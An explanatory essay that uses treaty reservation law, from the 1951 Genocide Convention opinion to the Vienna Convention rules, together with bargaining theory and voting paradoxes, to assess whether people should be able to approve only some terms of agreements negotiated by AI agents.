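# Treaty reservations and partial acceptance as a model for approving parts of AI-negotiated agreements

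## What partial acceptance is, and why AI negotiation raises the question

A treaty reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of certain terms for itself. A state that likes most of a treaty but cannot accept one article can often join without that article. Some treaties prohibit this because their negotiators designed them as package deals, in which the parties traded concessions and intend the terms to be accepted or rejected together. Governments, parliaments and voters have long argued over when a party may accept only part of a text.

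The argument has lately become relevant outside diplomacy because AI systems have begun to bargain with one another on behalf of people and companies. This raises the question of whether the people bound by such an agreement could approve some of its terms and refuse others. States have long faced much the same question, since the officials who negotiate a treaty are rarely the people who give it final approval.

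### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, sets out the steps, starting with who can act for a state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so because of their office. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state's authorities name the person and the acts he or she may perform. If someone without that authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards.

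The representatives negotiate a text and adopt it. Adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draft the text. At an international conference, it instead requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. The representatives then authenticate the text, usually by signing or initialling it, which makes the wording definitive.

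For some treaties signature also binds the state, but for the ones that matter here the state binds itself later, by ratification. Ratification in the Convention's sense is an international act by which a state establishes its consent towards the other states, typically by exchanging documents with them or by lodging one with a depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. The treaty enters into force on the date it provides for or, if it has no such provision, once all the negotiating states have consented. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its core, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

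Each state's own law determines who must approve a treaty at home. Parliaments commonly vote on important treaties, and a few countries put some of them to the electorate. In everyday speech, "ratification" covers both this domestic approval and the international act that follows it. Here, a ratifier is the person or body whose approval makes a negotiated text binding, which can be a parliament, an electorate or the user of an AI agent. Parliaments and electorates vote after other people have negotiated the treaty and fixed its wording, while the other states wait. Changing their minds after ratification does little to help, because a state generally cannot use its own internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty.

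The damage a partial acceptance can do depends heavily on the number of parties. If one state strikes an article from a two-state treaty, it is in effect making a new proposal, and there is no treaty unless the other state agrees. In a treaty among forty states, one state's reservation does not change the legal relations among the other thirty-nine. The International Law Commission's *Reservations to treaties*, a summary of work by the United Nations body of jurists that develops international law, shows that the Commission drafted a separate guideline for "reservations" to two-party treaties and kept the word in quotation marks there.

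Three or four states can be in nearly the same position as two. Under the United Nations convention, a reservation needs every party's acceptance when the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each one agreed only on condition that the whole treaty apply among them all. Outside the special rules on reservations, a state's consent to part of a treaty counts only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree.

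### One page on a kitchen table

A written agreement among four housemates illustrates the vocabulary. Anna takes the smallest room, and in return the other three clean the bathroom without her. Everyone pays into a coffee fund. Nobody plays music after eleven. Dev, one of the four, was abroad during the negotiations, so his sister bargained for him, and he comes home to a finished agreement.

Dev does not drink coffee, so he signs the agreement with a reservation, an added line saying that he will neither pay into the coffee fund nor take coffee from the tin. This does little harm, because the other three can still buy coffee together and nobody agreed to any other term because of Dev's contribution. The coffee fund is a separable term, meaning that removing it takes away nobody's reason for agreeing to the rest.

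Suppose Dev leaves the coffee alone but strikes out the cleaning. Anna accepted the smallest room because the others would do that cleaning. Dev would keep the larger room her concession left him without doing the cleaning he owed in return. The room and the cleaning are linked terms, one conceded in return for the other, and to that extent the page is a package deal. If Anna had known he would do this, she would have asked for a different room.

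In both versions Dev engages in selective ratification, meaning that he is one of the people bound by a negotiated agreement and approves only some of its terms. He also marks the paper the same way, signing it and crossing out one clause. The wording doesn't show that the cleaning was traded for a bedroom while nothing was given for the coffee. Anna certainly remembers this and his sister may, but Dev wasn't there, so he has to ask one of them or guess.

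### Agents that bargain for people

An AI negotiating agent is an AI system that bargains with other parties on behalf of a person or organisation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran among its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. One man's agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

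Anthropic adds in a footnote that this is not how it thinks people should deploy agents. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls, so the experiment is decent evidence that agents can close deals but weak evidence about anything more complicated. In parallel runs, employees represented by a weaker model got worse deals and mostly did not notice, which suggests that people asked to ratify an agreement may not catch a bad bargain.

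According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a payments trade press article, companies' AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, but the companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

For now, consumers usually have to approve what their agents arrange. The Polish news report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI opened to a limited group of American subscribers on 13 November. An agent prepares the purchase, and the user checks the goods, the sum and the card before confirming with a face scan or a fingerprint. Walmart plans the same default, but with an option to let an agent spend up to a set limit. In a survey by Okta, only 31 per cent of respondents would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate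 and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), an IT company's account of its own demonstration, describes a consumer's agent bargaining with a hotel's agent through an intermediary program, with the consumer's approval required before any settlement.

Approval is simple in these consumer cases because each purchase is one thing at one price, so the buyer can only accept or reject the whole. Partial approval becomes possible when an agreement has many terms, and developers are moving toward agreements of that kind. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, lists customer service disputes and salary offers among the things that agents could eventually negotiate. A job offer involves pay, hours, holidays, notice and perhaps a ban on working for competitors, and a supply contract can involve many more terms.

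Two AI agents could settle dozens of points, trading one against another, in less time than a person needs to read the result. How much the person sees along the way depends on how often the agent checks back, and NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is still considering how often that should be. A user who is asked about every concession is more or less conducting the negotiation, while one who is asked only at the end gets a long finished text in which all the trades have already been made. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, imagines the extreme case, in which two agents discuss the price of a second-hand bicycle without checking back with the buyer at all.

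There is some reason to expect agents to ask for approval late. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 243 participants in a three-player trading game. People preferred an AI adviser that left the decision to them, but their groups' joint gains rose significantly only when players could hand their moves over to the AI.

### The worry about lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of the problem. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People control these systems explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so officials, workers and soldiers can use their discretion or refuse, and a government has to keep them reasonably content. The paper argues that as AI takes over the work, this dependence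 fades and the explicit controls weaken with it, even if nobody seizes power.

Parts of their argument come close to a ratifier's situation. They note that AI systems already help to draft contracts, and they expect that law could become so complex that people find it hard to deal with directly. They think democratic processes might formally persist but mean less, because politicians would still make the decisions while relying on AI for advice on what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. They doubt that close supervision would help, because AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would also lose ground to firms that do not.

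Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, but it seems fair to extend their argument to a single agreement. People who bargain in person can refuse to sign, but they also shape the terms and learn what the other side wanted and why an odd clause is there. If AI agents do the bargaining, people keep only the power to refuse. Someone who then taps "approve" under forty pages has formally consented, but it is hard to say how much that consent means beyond the formality.

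*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That objection has less force against the narrower worry that a person could lose influence over one contract, which doesn't depend on decades of continuous AI improvement. It is enough that agents can bargain over many terms and that the resulting text is longer than the person is willing to read.

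### What a ratifier could answer

Suppose both agents have finished their work and a person has such a text to review. The rules could allow the person three kinds of answer.

An approval process could allow only a yes or a no to the whole agreement. Legislatures call this an up-or-down vote, with no amendments allowed, and the confirmation step in ChatGPT Wallet works the same way for a single purchase. This ensures that the parties are bound to exactly what their negotiators agreed. But the longer the text, the more good terms the ratifier must give up to refuse one bad clause. The ratifier will therefore often accept the clause, and a shrewd counterpart can work out in advance roughly how much the ratifier will accept.

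They could allow approval of only part of a text, which is what a state attempts with a reservation and what Dev did at the kitchen table. In principle, this gives the ratifier far more options. If a text has ten terms and the ratifier may keep or strike each one, there are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible results, compared with two in an up-or-down vote. But the other side has agreed to only one of the 1,024. It would readily accept some of the rest, as Dev's housemates would accept his line about the coffee. Others would leave it making a concession for which it no longer gets anything, and the ratifier is badly placed to tell which are which.

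The ratifier could also send the text back to the negotiators with a note of what is wrong. This protects the trades better, because the other side can ask for something in return for the change or refuse it. Between states, this is slow and awkward because the wording is definitive and some of the other states may already have ratified it. AI agents might finish another round in minutes, which could make this option far more practical for them than it has ever been for foreign ministries. But a person who receives a new forty-page draft every hour is not obviously better off, and a counterpart that expects endless rounds has good reason to hold back its best offer.

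Approving part of the text looks like the most attractive of these answers to someone who took no part in the bargaining. They can refuse the one term they would never have agreed to and keep the rest, without waiting for another round. Does this give them a real choice, or does it undo the trades that made the other terms available?

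## A worked bargain: what happens when each side approves only the terms it likes

A small example shows most of the effects of partial approval. Suppose the AI agents of a furniture maker, A, and a shop, B, have agreed on four terms. The shop will pay for its furniture in advance (T1), which spares the maker an expensive loan and costs the shop a little interest. The maker will sell to no other shop in the city (T2). The two businesses will share a delivery van (T3). The maker will take back any furniture the shop hasn't sold by the end of the season (T4). The table shows each term's value to each side, in thousands of pounds a year, compared with no agreement.

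| Term | Worth to the maker (A) | Worth to the shop (B) |
|---|---|---|
| T1: payment in advance | +8 | −3 |
| T2: exclusive sales | −2 | +7 |
| T3: shared van | +5 | +1 |
| T4: returns | −4 | +6 |
| All four terms | 7 | 11 |

Both sides gain from the full agreement. Each term is worth more to the side that wants it than the other side loses by accepting it, so together the terms create a combined gain of 18, more than any smaller selection would. The owners of the two businesses now read what their agents have agreed, and the rules let them strike out terms.

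### Striking out the unwelcome terms

The maker sees two terms that cost it money, exclusive sales and returns, while the shop sees only one, payment in advance.

| Who strikes out what | Maker (A) | Shop (B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody strikes anything | 7 | 11 | Both agree |
| The maker strikes returns (T4) | 11 | 5 | Both still gain |
| The maker strikes exclusive sales (T2) | 9 | 4 | Both still gain |
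| The maker strikes both | 13 | −2 | The shop walks away |
| The shop strikes payment in advance (T1) | −1 | 14 | The maker walks away |
| Each side strikes everything it dislikes | 5 | 1 | Only the shared van survives |

If the maker strikes out returns, it gets 11 instead of 7, and the shop gets 5 instead of 11. Since 5 is better than nothing, a shop with no other supplier in view will probably sign, though reluctantly. The maker gains 4 and the shop loses 6, so their combined total falls by 2. Striking exclusive sales instead would leave both worse off than striking returns, because the maker would gain only 2 and the shop would lose 7.

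A greedy maker strikes both and expects 13. But the shop would then pay in advance and get only a share in a van in return, which leaves it at −2, so it walks away and both sides get nothing. The maker can't see this from its own column, where 13 is the best number. To know when to stop striking terms, the maker has to know roughly what each term is worth to the shop, and an owner who took no part in the bargaining usually doesn't know that.

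The shop has the same right to strike out terms, but using it would end the deal. The one term it dislikes is the only large thing the maker gets, and without it the maker is at −1. The maker made two modest concessions and can take one back without ending the deal, while the shop made a single big one. A right to strike out terms therefore favours whichever side made its concessions in small pieces, regardless of which side got the better deal. Here the shop gains more from the full agreement than the maker does.

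With four terms there are 16 possible results, including no agreement. Nine of them leave both sides better off than no agreement would. Only two of those nine, the full agreement and the agreement without returns, are efficient, meaning that no other result would help one side without hurting the other. A ratifier who strikes terms at random therefore has a fair chance of leaving a deal that benefits both sides, but a poor chance of leaving an efficient one.

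Suppose that both owners mark up the page at the same time and must accept whatever is left. If the shop leaves the page alone, the maker does better by striking both its unwelcome terms (13 instead of 7). If the shop strikes payment in advance, the maker still does better by striking (5 instead of −1). The shop also does better by striking, with 14 instead of 11 if the maker leaves the page alone and 1 instead of −2 if the maker strikes. So each side should strike whatever the other does, and they end up sharing a van, which is worth 5 to the maker and 1 to the shop. Their total is 6, when the full agreement would have given them 18. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

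### How negotiators respond to the threat

The agents will know the approval rules before they start bargaining, and will probably take them into account. Suppose the maker may strike out terms and the shop may then only accept or refuse what remains. The shop's agent can see that the maker will strike the returns term from the full agreement, leaving the shop with 5.

Withdrawing payment in advance would backfire, though the shop might think of it first because that is the concession the maker keeps. Without it, the maker can safely strike both exclusive sales and returns, because the shop will still accept the van for the 1 it is worth. Payment in advance was protecting the shop by making the stripped-down deal bad enough to refuse.

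A smaller concession works better. Suppose the shop's agent offers to pay only half in advance, which is worth +4 to the maker and −1.5 to the shop. The maker still strikes returns, and it still can't strike exclusive sales as well, because the shop would then be at −0.5 and would leave. The maker ends up with 7 and the shop with 6.5, which is more than the 5 the shop was expecting. The maker would also have got 7 from the original agreement with no right to strike anything, so the right has left the shop 4.5 worse off and the maker no better off.

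I chose these numbers, and others would leave the maker a little ahead or a little behind. The incentives carry over to other bargains, though. A negotiator who expects the other side to keep a concession and cross out what was promised in return will offer less to begin with. It can also pad the text with demands it doesn't care about, so that the ratifier has something to cross out. If the shop had no chance to refuse the deal after the maker's strike-outs, it could safely offer only terms it likes for their own sake, which here means the van. The harm from partial approval may therefore be thinner deals rather than broken ones, and nobody will see the concessions that negotiators decided not to make.

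### What bargaining theory proves about packages

The maker and the shop gained because each gave way on terms that mattered more to the other. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) works out how far this holds in general for two self-interested software agents with several issues to settle, comparing three procedures. In the package procedure, every offer covers all the issues, and the other agent must accept or reject the whole, as in an up-or-down vote. In the simultaneous procedure, the agents discuss all the issues at the same time but settle each one independently. In the sequential procedure, they settle one issue after another.

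In the model, each issue is a pie of size 1, and the agents take turns proposing how to divide it. If they haven't agreed after a fixed number of rounds (the deadline), neither gets anything. The pies also shrink by a fixed factor each round (discounting), much as goods perish or inflation reduces what a price is worth. Values are additive, meaning each agent multiplies its share of each pie by a weight for how much it cares about that issue and adds up the results.

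Fatima and colleagues solve the model backwards. Whoever makes the offer in the last round can take everything, because the other agent gets nothing by refusing. In the round before, the proposer has to give the other agent exactly what that agent could get by waiting. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the first agent opens with an offer that the second accepts. In a package, the proposer can give the other agent the required amount in many ways, and it looks for the one that leaves it with the most value. It starts with the issue it values least relative to the other agent and gives away as much of that issue as it has to.

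In one of their examples, two agents bargain over three pies for up to two rounds, and the pies lose half their size after the first round. The first agent values the full-sized pies at 1, 2 and 3, and the second values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. By waiting, the second agent could get all three half-sized pies, worth 0.875 to it. If the agents settle the third pie separately from the other two, they split it evenly, and the first agent ends with a total of 3.75. If they bargain over all three together, the first agent gives up seven eighths of the first pie and keeps everything else, for a total of 5.125.

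The second agent gets 0.875 under both the package and simultaneous procedures, so in this example the entire improvement from the package goes to the agent that moves first. This fits the theorem's description of the package deal as "optimal for both parties" in the sense shown by the proof, which is that neither agent does worse under the package procedure than under the simultaneous one. The theorem also ranks the simultaneous procedure above the sequential one for both agents. The package outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division could make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The other two procedures may miss such outcomes because they rule out trades between separately settled issues.

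The ranking still holds when the agents don't know each other's weights, although they may need several rounds to agree. The other assumptions matter more.

Without deadlines the evidence is mixed. Fatima and colleagues cite a model by Inderst in which the package is still best, and one by Bac and Raff in which one side is unsure how patient the other is and settling issues one at a time can be better under certain conditions. Discounting makes the sequential procedure do worse than the simultaneous one because later pies have shrunk by the time the agents reach them. Without discounting, that disadvantage would disappear.

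The assumption that values add up is the one most likely to fail in a real contract. In the furniture bargain, the shop may value exclusive sales at 7 only because it can return what it doesn't sell, which makes it willing to stock the maker's whole range. Suppose that without returns the exclusive right is worth only 1. If the maker now strikes out returns, the shop is at −1, not 5, so a strike-out that looked safe ends the deal. Fatima and colleagues note that when values don't simply add up, agents can only approximate the best trade, so even a package may not be Pareto optimal. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) addresses such negotiations by mapping which issues affect the value of which others, though so far only for two agents and yes-or-no issues. Many current tests still assume additive values. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation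 in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), for instance, language models play a hiring manager and a candidate who bargain over salary, bonus, holidays and start date, with values that add up.

The theorem doesn't prove that ratifiers must never strike a term. In the basic model every share of a pie is worth at least zero, so neither agent wants to strike anything. The theorem also compares procedures that the agents follow from start to finish. Selective ratification mixes two of them, since the agents bargain over a package and the ratifier then treats each term as if they had settled it separately. This can leave the other side worse off than separate bargaining would have. If the maker and the shop had bargained over returns separately, the shop would have offered something for them in that clause, perhaps a fee for each returned chair. In the package, the payment for returns is in another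 clause, so the maker can strike returns and keep the payment.

Linking can also serve one side at the other's expense. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) analyses a seller who bargains with one buyer over many goods and can make each offer depend on everything that has happened so far. When the number of goods grows faster than the loss from waiting shrinks, the seller can extract the gains from trade, but only if it can link the goods. A package also makes good trades possible without guaranteeing them. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), only 0.7 per cent of the simulated negotiators' agreements were Pareto optimal.

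### When the ratifier is a group

So far each side has had one owner with one set of preferences, but a ratifier can also be a parliament, an electorate or a company's board. Suppose three people must vote on an agreement with three terms, and write Y for approving a term and N for striking it. The first voter wants YYN, the second YNY and the third NYY. Each term passes by two votes to one, so the group approves YYY, a combination that no voter chose.

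*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1998) gives this problem its name. The paradox occurs when the combination that wins term by term gets the fewest votes of any combination. In the three-voter case, YYY ties for last with four other combinations, all with no votes. A draft of the article also has a stricter case with 13 voters, in which every contest is decided by 7 to 6 and the winner is the only one of the eight combinations with no votes.

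This result occurs because counting votes term by term amounts to a points system. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every term on which they agree and takes one away for every term on which they differ. In the three-voter case, YYY gets one point from each ballot, for a total of 3. YYN gets 3 points from the voter who chose it and loses 1 from each of the other two, ending with 1. The scores are therefore the same whether three voters each wanted something slightly different or one voter wanted exactly YYY.

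This can happen in real votes. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. The budget passed on Democratic votes alone, while the trade agreement won the votes of 75 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats. This case is milder, and because the two bills were never a package, it is hard to call the outcome wrong.

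In November 1990, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions on subjects from child care to term limits. Brams and colleagues had data from the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions won a majority. None of those voters had voted with the majority on all 28.

The paper calls it "no great surprise" that nobody voted for the winning combination. Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers, so more than 99 per cent of them would have got no votes even if no two voters had answered alike. Any particular combination, including the winning one, was likely to be among them. Even the most common ballot, which left all 28 questions blank, accounted for only 1.75 per cent of the total. The case shows how quickly the number of combinations can exceed the number of voters, which would matter for a small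 board voting on a long contract. It is very weak evidence on whether the county got a result it disliked.

Three environmental propositions from the same ballot are better evidence, since they allow only eight combinations of yes and no votes. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker look at bond measures for buying forests, for water projects and for parks. In Los Angeles County the forest and park measures passed and the water measure narrowly failed. Only 5.9 per cent of voters had chosen that combination, while 25.8 per cent had voted for all three measures and 25.3 per cent against all three. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker consider the result a dubious compromise. But ballots record only what each voter chose, and someone who wanted all three measures may have been fairly content with two.

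### Separable preferences

Whether such results matter depends largely on how voters see the connections between terms. *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections* (Conitzer and Xia, 2012) gives the standard definition of separable preferences, under which what a voter wants on each issue does not depend on how the other issues turn out. A voter with such preferences can answer every question honestly and never regret an answer once she learns the other results.

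Brams and colleagues illustrate the opposite with two propositions, one to lengthen prison sentences and one to build prisons. A voter might want both, but think that longer sentences without new prisons would be the worst outcome. Whether she should vote for longer sentences depends on the result of the prison-building vote, which she doesn't know when she votes. With two propositions, 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes are separable in this sense. With three, 384 of 40,320 are, or less than 1 per cent.

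Those fractions probably overstate the problem, because they are calculated as if every ranking were equally likely, and real opinions cluster. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) is mainly about the opposite danger, forcing voters to take issues together, but it cites evidence that preferences are separable more often than not, even on related questions such as abortion access and welfare payments.

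If the three voters above have separable preferences and care equally about each term, each gets two of the three things they wanted, and YYY is a decent compromise. If each of them thinks the budget will cover only two terms, YYY may be the worst outcome for all three. Separability makes the result easier to accept, but it doesn't remove the paradox, as Conitzer and Xia point out, because the paradox depends only on voters' first choices.

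A majority can lose on most of the issues even when each term is decided by majority vote. Suppose five people vote on three terms that matter equally to them. Two want YYY, and the other three want YNN, NYN and NNY. Every term passes by 3 to 2. Yet the last three voters each disagree with the result on two of the three terms and would rather reject everything, so an up-or-down vote on the full text would fail by 3 to 2. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) treats it as a conflict between the majority on each issue and the majority on the proposal as a whole. The paradox requires fairly close votes. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), it cannot occur when the majorities average at least three quarters, and in this example they average three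 fifths.

Separable preferences are also easy to confuse with separable terms. The shop's preferences are separable because it would rather not pay in advance, whatever happens to the van or the returns. But payment in advance is not a separable term, because without it the maker has no reason to agree to the rest. A ratifier can therefore be sure which terms it dislikes and still break the deal by striking them.

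A group can lose a deal this way without meaning to. Suppose the furniture maker is a cooperative with five members who vote on each term. Two members want to strike only exclusive sales, two want to strike only returns, and one wants to strike both. The cooperative therefore strikes both terms, each by 3 votes to 2. The remaining deal is worth 13 to the cooperative and −2 to the shop, so the shop refuses to sign. Four of the five members had voted to strike only one term, and the shop would have signed either version.

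## The Genocide Convention and the rules on reservations

In the furniture bargain, the shop could walk away if the maker struck out too much. For several decades before 1951, each party to a treaty had a stronger power, because it could keep another state out of the treaty by refusing that state's reservation. That rule gave way after a dispute over the Genocide Convention, a treaty in which states had traded very few concessions. The rules that replaced it now apply to treaties of every kind, including those in which states traded many.

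### The older rule of unanimous consent

In 1925 Austria signed a convention on the drug trade with a reservation that would exempt it from part of the control system. Governments disagreed over whether the other parties had to consent. A committee of jurists at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, concluded that every party had to accept a reservation, just as if it had been proposed during the negotiations. Otherwise both the reservation and the signature attached to it were void. The League's Council adopted the committee's report in 1927 and told the Secretary-General to follow it.

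The rule treats a treaty as a contract and a reservation as a new offer. It protects linked terms well, because a state that made a concession in exchange for a term can block any state that tries to drop it. It is also slow. By August 1930, fourteen states had still not replied about Hungary's reservations to the 1926 Slavery Convention, and ten had not replied about those of the United States. The states of the American continent used a looser system, in which a reserving state became a party even if others rejected its reservation, but the treaty did not apply between it and those states.

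The United Nations General Assembly approved the Genocide Convention unanimously on 9 December 1948. The Convention has no article on reservations. Article IX lets any party to a dispute about the Convention, including one over a state's responsibility for genocide, take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears cases between states. By the end of 1950, eight states had made eighteen reservations to several articles, and all eight had made one to Article IX.

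Some parties objected. The Secretary-General, who kept the treaty's records, had to know whether the eight states were parties, partly because the Convention would enter into force only after twenty states had joined. In November 1950 the General Assembly asked the Court for advice.

### The Court's test

The International Court of Justice replied, by seven votes to five, in its *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951). The majority agreed that a reservation cannot affect a state that has not consented to it, and that keeping a treaty whole was "of undisputed value as a principle". But they found several reasons to apply this principle less strictly to the Genocide Convention.

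One reason was how delegates had drafted the Convention. They approved the final text unanimously, but they had settled its contents by a series of majority votes. A state that loses such a vote faces an article it never agreed to and may need a reservation in order to join. Just before the General Assembly approved the text, several delegates had announced that their governments could join only with reservations. The Court's majority inferred that the states had accepted that some reservations would be possible.

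They also denied that unanimous consent was a rule of law. In their view, it was an administrative practice started by the League's Council. States had objected to reservations too rarely for the practice to become a legal rule, and the American states followed a different one.

The majority's argument about the Convention's purpose matters most for package deals. States had adopted the Convention to protect human groups from destruction, and the majority reasoned that the parties to such a treaty "do not have any interests of their own". No state was trading concessions with another, so it made no sense to look for a balance between what each gave and received. A state that made a reservation might weaken the common effort, but it would not be keeping another state's concession while withholding its own.

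The majority reasoned from this that the parties, who wanted as many states as possible to join, could not have meant to exclude a state over a minor reservation or to sacrifice the point of the Convention to attract members. It concluded that a reserving state can be a party if its reservation is compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. Each existing party judges this for itself. One that finds the reservation incompatible can object and treat the reserving state as an outsider, while another accepts the same reservation and treats the state as a party.

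The majority also held that a state which has signed but not ratified can give notice of an objection, but the objection takes effect only when the state ratifies. An objection from a state that has not signed has no legal effect. The majority did not decide whether a reservation to Article IX passed the test, because the General Assembly had asked only abstract questions.

### The case for keeping the treaty whole

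Four of the dissenters, Judges Guerrero, McNair, Read and Hsu Mo, argued in a joint opinion that unanimous consent was the law when states negotiated the Convention, and that the delegates knew it. The rapporteur of the drafting committee had told the delegates that a state making reservations would not be a party unless the other states accepted them. If the delegates had wanted a looser rule, they could have listed the articles that a state might exclude, as the negotiators of many earlier treaties had done.

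The four judges saw a basic difference between permission given in advance and a claim made afterwards. Negotiators who list the optional articles have agreed that they would rather have a state join without those articles than not join. A state that decides for itself, after the text is closed, that an article can be left out has no such agreement to rely on.

The dissenters also doubted that the test could work. Everyone agreed that the Convention's purpose was to repress genocide, but it was unclear whether that purpose included the disputed articles on courts and extradition. If each party judged for itself, nobody could be sure which states were in the treaty. If one of the twenty states needed to bring the Convention into force joined with a disputed reservation, some parties would think it was in force and others would not. Parties could settle the argument by going to the Court under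 Article IX, but all eight states had made reservations to that article. The dissenters would rather have lost a state than admitted it on terms that the existing parties rejected.

Judge Alvarez, the fifth dissenter, would have allowed no reservations. He argued that states had had their chance to criticise the text in the General Assembly and could not return to those points later. He also preferred a short text that everyone accepts to an ambitious one full of reservations. He expected states to join anyway because they would not want to be left out, and noted that they had accepted the whole United Nations Charter despite many complaints about it. His prediction looks optimistic, because a state loses much less by staying outside the Genocide Convention than by giving up a seat in the United Nations. The United States did eventually join the Convention, but with a reservation requiring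 its specific consent before any dispute under Article IX could go to the Court.

The four judges were right to suspect that the new test would spread. In 1969 the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties made it the general rule for treaties that do not say otherwise. The majority had justified the test on the ground that the parties to the Genocide Convention had no private advantages to protect. The general rule is not limited to treaties of that kind, so it also governs those in which every article was accepted in exchange for another.

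### The Vienna rules, step by step

Article 17 of the Vienna Convention generally limits joining only part of a treaty. Reservations are an exception with their own rules.

A reservation must first satisfy Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may make a reservation when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Negotiators who want a package deal can therefore protect it with a single sentence banning reservations. Without one, the object-and-purpose test is the main remaining limit.

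Article 20 of the United Nations convention then settles whose acceptance the reservation needs:

- If the treaty expressly authorises the reservation, nobody's, unless the treaty provides otherwise.
- If a few states negotiated the treaty as a whole that must apply among them all, every party's. This is Article 20(2), the old unanimity rule kept for small packages.
- If the treaty sets up an international organisation, the acceptance of that organisation's competent body, again unless the treaty provides otherwise.
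- In all other cases, that of at least one other contracting state. The reserving state is then a party in relation to each state that accepts.

Under the last of these rules, an objection has much less effect than it did in 1927. It prevents the treaty from entering into force between the two states only if the objecting state definitely says that it should. The Vienna drafters thus reversed the 1951 majority's assumption that the treaty would not apply between the two states unless they came to an understanding.

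The law treats a state as having accepted a reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months of being notified, or by the date on which it joins the treaty if that is later. This also applies to the small packages under Article 20(2), so a party that conceded something in exchange for a term can lose the protection of that term because an official missed a deadline. A state that signs with a reservation and ratifies later must confirm the reservation when it ratifies. It can withdraw the reservation at any time without anyone's consent.

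Under Article 21, an accepted reservation changes the affected terms to the same extent for both the reserving state and the accepting state in their dealings with each other. If a state objects but leaves the treaty in force, the terms to which the reservation relates do not apply between the two states "to the extent of the reservation".

### One reservation, four states

Suppose thirty states conclude a fishing treaty with three main terms. It limits catches, lets each party's inspectors board the others' boats, and opens each party's ports to the others' boats. The text does not mention reservations. One state, the Reserver, ratifies the treaty but excludes the boarding term. Of the other states, the Accepter accepts this reservation, the Objector objects without adding anything, and the Refuser objects and declares that the treaty will not be in force between itself and the Reserver.

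| Pair | Catch limits | Boarding | Ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserver and Accepter | Apply | Does not apply, either way | Apply |
| Reserver and Objector | Apply | Does not apply, either way | Apply |
| Reserver and Refuser | Do not apply | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Accepter, Objector and Refuser with one another | Apply | Applies | Apply |

The table assumes that the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The effect of an incompatible reservation is a separate and harder question, which human rights courts have done the most to address.

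The first two rows are identical because, when a reservation removes a term completely, the Reserver in practice gets what it asked for whether the other state accepts or makes a simple objection. The rows would differ if the Reserver had substituted its own rule, for instance that inspectors may board only in port. Acceptance would bring that rule into force between the two states, and an objection would keep it out.

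The Refuser has a real sanction, but using it also hurts the Refuser, which loses any right against the Reserver under the catch limits it presumably wanted. Most states in its place would let the reservation stand. If the other twenty-six states don't object within a year, they end up in the same position as the Accepter.

### What reciprocity deters

The main safeguard in Article 21 is that a reservation applies in both directions, which is what "either way" means in the table. The Reserver does not have to let other states' inspectors aboard its boats, but it cannot send its own inspectors aboard theirs.

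A numerical example shows why this could be enough. Suppose that, between any two parties, being inspected is a loss of 3 for a state and inspecting the other's boats is a gain of 5, so the boarding term gives each a net gain of 2. If the Reserver could drop its duty and keep its right, it would gain 5 and the other state would lose 3. Both would be tempted to do this, as both businesses were in the furniture bargain when each could strike out whatever it disliked. But if the term disappears in both directions, each state gets 0, so the Reserver does better by leaving the term alone and keeping its gain of 2. Francesco Parisi and Catherine Ševčenko analysed Article 21 in this way in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21(1) of the Vienna Convention* (2003), arguing that a state that excuses itself from a duty automatically excuses everyone else from that duty towards it, and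 so gains nothing by doing so in a balanced exchange.

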